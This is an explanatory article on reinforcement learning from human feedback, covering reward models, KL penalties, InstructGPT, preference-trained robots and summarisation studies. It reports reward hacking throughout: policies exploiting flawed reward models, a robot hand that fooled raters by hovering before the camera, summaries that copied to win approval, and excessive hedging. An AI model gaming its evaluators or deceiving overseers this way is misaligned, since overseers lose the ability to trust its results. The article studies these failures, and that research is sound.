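# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how people steer the improvement of AI components

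## How human judgments change a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training shifts the first model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and began applying it to language models in 2019. It became famous in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF. Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have also used the method.

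A chat assistant usually depends on several trained models, called AI components, that each do one job: the assistant itself, a model that scores its answers, and perhaps a critic that looks for mistakes. The people who steer these components are their supervisors, and they fall into two groups, raters and designers. Raters compare, score, mark or correct outputs for training. Designers decide which behaviour they want, write the raters' instructions, and accept or reject the result.

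### Choosing is easier than defining

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *The RLHF Book*, uses a thermostat as an easy case, with a reward of one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and zero otherwise. The formula is harder to write for a household robot or a car in busy city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Designers who try to write one tend to reward something that merely accompanies success, and the program then finds ways to earn the reward without succeeding. The survey's examples include programs that collect intermediate points but never reach the goal, and programs that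 leave a game early to avoid negative points.

Language is even harder to score with a rule. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, then asks which poem is better. Nearly anyone can pick one, but hardly anyone could write a rule that scores every possible goldfish poem and agrees with their own picks, because the reasons, such as a forced rhyme or one verse too many, change from poem to poem.

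Why not have people write good answers, then, and train the model to imitate them? RLHF does begin that way, but Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons why imitation falls short. Good examples may not exist. A learner that imitates has trouble getting better than the person it imitates, and people often don't act as they would want a machine to act. A choice asks less of the rater: someone who can't write a decent poem can still tell which of two is worse. (This presumes a rater who can tell. Give the same person two long proofs and the advantage may vanish.)

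### From demonstrations to scores

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the version of the process that became standard. They started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 continued text but did not reliably do what people asked. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it returned three more writing assignments of the same sort.

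OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers tested candidates, looking for roughly 75% agreement with their own rankings and their own flags on sensitive text. They also graded sample answers that the candidates had written. The researchers' preferences therefore influenced the process before the contractors made any judgments for training.

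The raters first wrote example answers, called demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Raters had to invent most of these prompts because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The resulting model did better than GPT-3 in later tests. But a demonstration shows only one acceptable answer, not which answers would be worse.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking yields many comparisons. Any two raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, about the same as the 73% agreement among researchers on an earlier OpenAI project, who judged only summaries. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's judgment for most comparisons, so an unusual opinion or a careless click can't be told apart from a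 considered majority view in the training data.

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and the raters had produced choices. The reward model turns one into the other. OpenAI took a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and replaced its last layer, the one that picks the next word, with a layer that puts out a single score for a prompt and an answer. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

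$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training compares this prediction with what the rater did. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

If the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the gap is 1.0, and it predicts that a rater prefers A 73% of the time. If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap much more strongly. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores changes none of them. OpenAI used this property to shift the scale so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero.

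The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and treats disagreement among raters as noise. If half of the raters like brief answers and half like long ones, the best-fitting scores are close together, as if nobody cared about length. The training data also omits the raters' reasons. A rater may have preferred an answer for its accuracy despite its tone, but the data records only the choice, so the feature behind it must be inferred from thousands of other choices.

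To test how well reward models reproduce human judgments, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgments they were trained on. Raters agreed with one another at roughly the same rate, so there was little room to improve on these data.

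### From scores to behaviour

The final stage of InstructGPT's training involved no raters. It used about 31,000 prompts that customers had sent to earlier versions. The model being trained is called the policy at this stage, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. The policy wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy's parameters. This happened 256,000 times.

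A reward model that is right about 70% of the time makes a risky target. Push hard enough and the policy finds answers that score well for bad reasons, which is over-optimisation: a higher score no longer means an answer that people prefer. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

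where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the probability under the current policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The designers choose the weight $\beta$. The logarithm, or log-ratio, is zero for an answer whose probability hasn't changed. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which gives the penalty its name.

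Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model scores two answers. The first scores 3.0, but its log-ratio is 12, so the policy is now about 160,000 times as likely to produce it as at the start. It nets $3.0 - 0.1 \times 12 = 1.8$. The second scores 2.5 with a log-ratio of 2, which makes it about seven times as likely as before, and nets $2.5 - 0.1 \times 2 = 2.3$. Training therefore reinforces the second answer more strongly, despite its lower score. With the much lighter weight that OpenAI used, 0.02, the answers would net 2.76 and 2.46, and the first would come out ahead. The two are equal when $\beta$ is 0.05. The designer's choice of $\beta$ thus determines how far training follows the reward model's copy of the raters' judgment rather than the model's earlier behavior.

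In the book's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert splits the adjustment, called a policy-gradient update, into two factors that are multiplied together. One is the direction in which to change the parameters so that a particular answer becomes more likely, and the other is a number for how good that answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger change the further the number is from zero. Most algorithms measure goodness against an average, so ordinary answers cause little change. With only the two answers above, the average is 2.05. The first falls 0.25 below it and the second is 0.25 above it, so the update would make the first answer less likely even though it has the higher score. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits the size of each step and adds another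 model to estimate how good each part of an answer was.

In the standard setup, the reward model gives the whole answer a single score. If a 300-word answer contains one false sentence, the score may drop, but it doesn't show which sentence was false. Working out which parts of an output raised or lowered the reward is called credit assignment. With only one score per answer, the algorithm can do this only by averaging over many answers.

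Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

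The model might simply have learned to please its own graders. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired more raters, who had produced none of the training data and taken no screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original graders. But they came from the same vendors, and 40 mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia are a small, narrow sample of the people who use such models. The researchers acknowledged this and claimed only that they had aligned a model to one specific group of people.

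### The shortcut, and the pipeline in 2026

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the raters' pairs, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra behind it. For the best possible policy under the KL penalty, an answer's reward equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's, so the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model's scores. Training then raises the chosen answer's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's.

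*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results as good as PPO's or better with almost no tuning, and left open how over-optimisation would show up without an explicit reward. Groups that release their models openly began adopting DPO in late 2023. Supervisors can test a separate reward model by itself before any policy trains against it, an advantage that Kaufmann and colleagues stress and that DPO lacks. In the RLHF Book, Lambert thinks reinforcement learning keeps winning out over the simpler methods despite being troublesome to run, though he admits that the benefit is hard to quantify.

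Lambert's RLHF Book, whose print edition came out in July 2026, treats RLHF as one part of *post-training*, everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text from the web. It lists three methods. Instruction tuning is a newer name for the demonstration stage. Preference tuning includes RLHF and DPO, and Lambert credits it mainly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the rater with a check such as a matching answer or a passing test, and most of the innovation now happens there. People also supply less of the data than they used to, partly because of AI feedback, in which a model judges outputs under instructions or rules that people wrote.

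Two published recipes show how the proportions have changed. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, which it released in full in 2024, on about a million instruction examples, most of them synthetic, then on about a million preference pairs, and then briefly on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reversed this order for its 2025 reasoning model R1, training it at length on checkable problems early and adding reward models for general preferences only in the last of four stages. Lambert writes that leading commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but that the developers of the most complex models don't publish full details of how they trained them. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much a current assistant's behaviour depends on human raters.

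### Shaping, checking and redirecting

People do three jobs in RLHF, though a chart of the process shows only the first, when they write and rank answers at the beginning. Shaping is giving the signal that training follows, which includes the demonstrations, the rankings and the instructions behind both. Checking is testing what training produced. Redirecting is changing the signal, the instructions or the decision to release because of what the check found. Kaufmann and colleagues include redirecting in their definition of RLHF, which they distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning because people keep refining the objective as training goes on.

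The reward model was trained on comparisons of an earlier model's answers. As the policy changes, it produces kinds of answers that no rater has compared, so the reward model's scores for them are guesses. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and correcting it requires new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Ouyang and colleagues noted that one can repeat the comparison and training stages indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

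The first InstructGPT models trained with reinforcement learning did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. The training had made the assistant more helpful but had unintentionally damaged other skills. A heavier KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to its starting point, lowered the reward considerably and never fully repaired the damage on the two tests used to compare remedies. Mixing ordinary web text back into the training, so that the policy kept training on its original task alongside the new one, worked better. It removed most of the losses, and raters liked the answers as much as before, although reading comprehension and translation still lagged somewhat.

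The instructions to raters also changed. Early on, raters marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The designers dropped this question because it made raters speculate about how somebody might use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrates a protected group. They also knowingly gave raters different priorities at different stages, with helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The finished models would carry out a harmful request in most cases.

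One of InstructGPT's faults, excessive hedging, may come from the instructions given to its raters. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instruction to reward epistemic humility. Raters may have tended to favour answers that hedge, and the reward model may then have learned that preference. They did not test this explanation. They proposed having raters find the prompts on which the model does worst and judge its answers, then training it again.

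## A simulated robot learns a backflip from people's choices

The InstructGPT researchers proposed going back to the raters after training. Five years earlier, in 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had kept raters at work during training. In their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people taught policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games by choosing between short video clips.

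People had trained programs by hand before. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict the key presses and takes whichever action it expects to earn the most approval. Nine people trained Tetris players this way. By the third game the players cleared about 66 lines on average, when most of the self-taught programs used for comparison had barely begun to learn. (The best of those eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games.)

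Live approval makes credit assignment easier because it arrives within moments of the action being judged, but the trainer has to watch the whole time. This is manageable when a program can learn the task in minutes. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), for example, nine trainers each needed only 15 minutes to teach a policy to play Atari Bowling at least as well as the trainer did. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train policies that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch.

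### Two clips and four answers

Instead of training the agent live, raters worked through a queue of clips. They compared two at a time, each one to two seconds long, and could answer that the left was better, the right was better, the two tied, or "can't tell". An answer took three to five seconds on average. The system counted a tie as an even split and discarded any pair the rater couldn't judge. Raters' instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore whatever might have led up to it. Atari raters first played the game themselves for five minutes.

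The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people's comparisons were more consistent. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which raters spent most of their time watching.

The reward model scored each moment of a clip and added up the scores. The Bradley–Terry formula then used the difference between two clips' totals to predict which one a rater would choose. An Atari clip contained 25 moments, so a single answer didn't show which moment had decided the rater's choice. The researchers also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people misclick even when one clip is obviously better.

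Three processes ran at once, without waiting for each other. In the first, the policy acted in the simulator and trained on the reward model's current scores. The second cut pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a rater. The third refitted the reward model to the answers received so far. The policy therefore kept training while a rater chose between clips, and the same action could earn a different score after the reward model changed.

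Raters judged less than 1% of what the policy did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### The backflip

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The reward formula for its standard task, moving forward, doesn't help it learn a backflip. It is easier for a person to recognise a backflip than to write a formula that describes one through heights, speeds and joint movements. After about 900 human comparisons, the policy could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. The judging took less than an hour, during which the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

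The OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation, with extra credit for height and a few other quantities. It produced a backflip too, though they found it much less elegant than the one learned from people's choices. That was their impression from watching the two robots, since a backflip has no official score. The researchers also made those choices themselves, so the result is weak evidence that an outsider could have taught the robot to backflip.

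The same method trained a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, where players score by overtaking, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars instead. The supervisors had changed the game's goal without changing its code. These were all small tasks, however. Hopper had no other skills for the training to damage, so its backflip doesn't show how to change one habit of a chat assistant while leaving the rest alone.

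### People against the true reward

To test the method numerically, the researchers used tasks that came with a reward formula and hid the reward from the policy. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen. They then compared the resulting policy with one trained on the true reward. They also tried a synthetic rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.

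On eight simulated-robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where people did better than the synthetic rater, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. Policies trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

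Atari games were harder, and on most of the seven tested, 5,500 human comparisons did as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, often about matching a synthetic set 40% smaller. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even training on synthetic comparisons never matched training on the true reward. In Q\*bert, the policy trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because the clips were too short to follow. The researchers also suspected that human comparisons did worse because contractors made mistakes, judged the same run differently, and sent answers in bursts that all covered the same stretch of play. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences between people and the synthetic rater mean little.

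In Enduro, by contrast, the policy trained on raters' choices beat the one trained on the true score. A beginner rarely overtakes anyone by chance, so the true score offers little to learn from, but raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Rewarding apparent progress can also backfire. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and found that people's feedback worked clearly worse than the synthetic rater's in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their raters favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped policies in repetitive, fruitless behaviour that the reward model scored well.

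### Which clips to ask about

Human time was scarce, so Christiano and colleagues tried to show raters the most informative pairs of clips. They trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the raters' answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the three predictions differed most. If the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a rater prefers the left clip, the answers so far evidently leave the question open, and a rater can settle it. If all three predict 50%, the clips may be equally good.

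Choosing the pairs that divided the models didn't reliably work. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed, the researchers picked pairs at random instead, and on some tasks this gave better results. They called their rule a crude approximation and thought a better one would estimate how useful an answer would be. A pair can divide the models because it shows something rare and unimportant, and then the answer won't help the policy much.

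Later results on asking about uncertain pairs are mixed but mostly negative. Ibarz and colleagues saw no gain over choosing pairs at random, so they went back to random choice. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), no selection rule significantly beat random choice on comparisons of text summaries. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a similar result for language models trained with online DPO. *LEMUR* (2026) did find a modest gain from asking about uncertain pairs in simulated control tasks, though the amount of behaviour in each clip mattered more. Work on better selection rules continues, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes sampling many plausible reward models instead of training several separately.

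### When the judgments stop

Another ablation had a clearer result. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning and trained the policies with no further feedback, the policies did badly. The reward model had about as many answers as usual, 700 for each robot task and about 5,000 for each game, and every answer agreed with the true reward because the synthetic rater supplied them.

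In Pong, each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle. Policies trained on the early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They repeated the same sequence of shots in rallies that could go on forever.

The researchers blamed distribution shift, saying that a reward model trained only on the early clips had captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, this probably happens because the paddle moves at random at first, so it misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point. The early comparisons would therefore contain plenty of evidence that missing a ball is bad and almost none that winning a point is good. Training against this reward model would still improve the policy by teaching it to return the ball.

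The policy now plays long rallies, which the reward model must score even though its training data contained none. Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the reward model may overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations and so steer the policy towards them. A rally contains no missed balls, so if a winning shot adds no reward and risks a miss, the policy gains nothing by attempting one. Further training strengthens the habit because every score comes from the same faulty reward model.

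Suppose the reward model gives a clip of a steady rally 1.0 and a clip of a point won 0.5. It predicts that a rater will prefer the winning clip only 38% of the time, and training pushes the policy towards rallies. With continuing feedback, a pair like this eventually reaches a rater, who picks the point. Refitting the reward model to that choice raises the score for winning and lowers the score for the rally. After several such answers, the scores might be 0.4 for the rally and 1.6 for the point, and the model would predict that raters prefer winning 77% of the time. The policy now gets more reward for its occasional winning shots, so it makes them more often. These shots then appear in more clips, which lets raters compare good attacks with poor ones.

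Raters can help correct a fault in the reward model without knowing it exists, just by preferring a point to a rally. Because the clips come from recent play, the more the policy exploits a mistake, the more often raters see it. To make new answers count, the researchers trained the reward model for the Atari games on only the latest 3,000 answers, so by the end of a run of 5,500 it no longer used any of the early judgments of random play.

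This correction works only if the policy sometimes wins a point. If it never does, the rater can only compare one rally with another and press "tie". Ibarz and colleagues found this limit in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which a beginner rarely does anything useful by chance. The policies made no progress from comparisons alone and first had to imitate recordings of an expert.

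The ablation's comparisons all showed a beginner, which left open whether a reward model also trained on skilled play could safely be left alone. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by taking the reward model from the end of a successful run in each of their nine games, freezing it, and training a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy didn't do significantly better in any game than one trained with continuing feedback, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, as the predicted reward climbed while the real score collapsed. Similar divergence sometimes appeared with continuing feedback, but it didn't last.

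So a frozen reward model sometimes works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) also reports that a frozen reward model was good enough to train on in some small simulated environments, where it already captured the true reward. In others it didn't, and the policy exploited it. Researchers can check whether a model captures the true reward in a game with a score, but for a backflip, or anything else without a formula, someone has to look at what the policy is doing.

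People can easily judge a behaviour by watching it when all of it is on screen and it lasts only a second or two, like a flip or a rally. Even so, OpenAI described one case in this project where raters were fooled. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More judgments from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behaviour. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth.

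## Training summaries against a fixed reward model

Judging a summary is slower and duller than judging a backflip, which a rater can do at a glance, because the rater has to read the source and check the summary's claims against it. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem when they moved from simulated robots to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on four tasks. For each prompt, a rater picked the best of four outputs.

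In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical description in the other. About 5,000 judgments were enough for raters to prefer the trained models to the original 88% and 86% of the time. It made no difference whether the judgments came during training or all at the start. The other two tasks, summarising news articles and Reddit posts, used up to 60,000 judgments. Continuing to collect judgments during training seemed to help here, as raters chose the resulting model about two times in three over one trained only on early judgments.

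### Raters who rewarded copying

Raters preferred the model's summaries to summaries written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A program that just copied the first three sentences did slightly better than the model with the same raters.

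The instructions told raters to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the source, but they didn't mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied even before this training, and a copied sentence is usually true. Its other summaries were mostly wrong (the researchers checked 30 from each dataset and found only six accurate in each). Raters therefore tended to pick the copied text, the reward model learned to score it highly, and training made the policy copy more. After training, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, as the instructions asked.

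Raters also preferred copied sentences to the summaries written by people. Accuracy doesn't explain this, because the researchers considered the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. In a blog post about the study, OpenAI said that raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Spotting a copied sentence takes much less effort than checking a paraphrase.

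The reward model could not distinguish a rater's careful preference from a shortcut that led to the same choice, and a more accurate model would only have predicted the shortcut more reliably. New judgments had corrected the reward model in Pong, but here raters kept using the same shortcut to judge the latest summaries, so each update reinforced it.

Quality control did not catch the problem. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This catches people who click at random, but not a habit that the trusted raters share. The researchers compared their own choices with the raters' only afterwards. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. For Reddit summaries, they agreed with the raters 38% of the time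 according to one figure in the paper and 46% according to another.

### A reversed sign

In the sentiment task, a programming error produced a much worse model. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the text that raters would like least now earned the most. Normally, such a mistake produces gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals together left the penalty doing its job. In the notation used earlier, the policy was in effect maximising

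$$-r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This rewards the model for writing fluent text that gets the lowest possible rating. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its tone was happy. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the passage it had to continue.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving raters something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop the line. Someone needed to be able to stop the run, because more ratings would not have fixed the bug. The raters' judgments were right, and the better the reward model learned them, the more precisely training would push the policy toward text they disliked.

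### Closer contact with raters

The follow-up project changed how OpenAI worked with raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit posts. The models first learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The researchers then sent raters comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model on all the answers collected so far. The reward model stayed fixed while a policy trained against it. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended batches because they leave time to check the judgments before using them. In the earlier system, the reward model could already have been trained on some of a poor rater's answers before anyone noticed the problem.

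The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, during which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. OpenAI paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

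Before reading the post or comparing its two summaries, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Raters could also ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or sometimes on video calls.

The researchers monitored the raters throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters, show them where they disagreed and dismiss the weakest. Most batches also included comparisons between the same supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. The researchers tracked how often the model won, because a change would have suggested that the raters' standards were drifting, and found that the rate stayed roughly constant.

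On one set of pairs, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for four options. Across the training data, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77% where the data allowed a check, but OpenAI usually collected one judgment per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Leaving out low-confidence answers made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help.

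Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation. For the larger model trained on feedback, the figure was about 70%, or 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. The project was expensive because it took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers couldn't afford to test whether putting the same effort into writing good examples would have worked as well.

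The large model copied no more from the posts than its supervised counterpart. Better-trained raters are probably part of the reason, but the model's starting point also matters. In the 2019 study, a model that began by imitating human summaries copied whole Reddit sentences only 6% of the time, even though it then trained on feedback from the earlier raters. Those raters preferred the model that copied heavily over this one for 80% of posts.

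### When a higher score means a worse summary

Even with better judgments, training against a fixed reward model improves a policy only up to a point. To find the limit, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Raters compared the results with human-written summaries. As the penalty became lighter and the policies moved further from their starting point, the reward model predicted ever stronger preferences for their summaries. People's actual preference rose at first and then fell, and eventually higher scores went with summaries people liked less.

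The horizontal axis of this curve is the KL divergence from the starting model. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.10, a policy trained against this reward model reached a divergence of 3.8. Lowering the weight to 0.07 gave 9.4, and lowering it to 0.05 gave 19. The policies behind the project's main results, which trained against later reward models, ended at 18 and 14. The worst published summaries came from a policy with a divergence of 250. For a summary of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), a divergence of 18 means that each token is, on average, about 1.4 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model. At 250, the factor is about 150.

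A policy at 250 summarized a complaint about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It described someone who wanted to learn gymnastics as a "dude" stubbornly putting it off. All eight published examples contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea that includes "pls". The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about, but they are badly written.

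The repeated pleas probably exaggerate a fault in the reward model. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. A reward model of the same size scored the summary higher with the question about two-thirds of the time. More than half of the posts in the training set came from a forum about relationships, where such questions are common. Length was another weakness. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

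These errors matter little while the policy writes ordinary summaries, but training pushes the policy toward text that exploits them. Only about 2,600 of the roughly 47,000 comparisons used to train this reward model included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy's divergence was 1.8. A policy with a divergence of 250 was writing text unlike anything the raters had judged. The final reward model also learned from comparisons of the stronger policies' summaries.

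### A reward model in place of people

Mapping the curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as the truth. In each pair of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

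They tried two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-$n$, leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, with a KL divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. For both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curves fit two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

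$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit of moving away from the starting policy, and $\beta$ describes how strongly errors in the proxy reduce that benefit as the distance grows. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of the experiments. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method.

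Take the reinforcement-learning formula with invented values, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$. Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}=e^{1.5}\approx 4.5,$$

which is a divergence of about 20 and a gold score of 1.8. By a divergence of 100 the score has dropped to 0.8, and at about 148 the policy is no better than when it started. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.3, the peak moves out to a divergence of about 106 and the score there rises to 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more useful training.

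The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-$n$ formula also predicted new results. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope. Neither formula fitted the proxy's own scores well, which is inconvenient because those are the scores designers can see during training.

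### What more labels and larger models bought

Larger reward models raised the peak gold score. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could be held constant across reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the model grew. More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though the trend was less tidy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not raise the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

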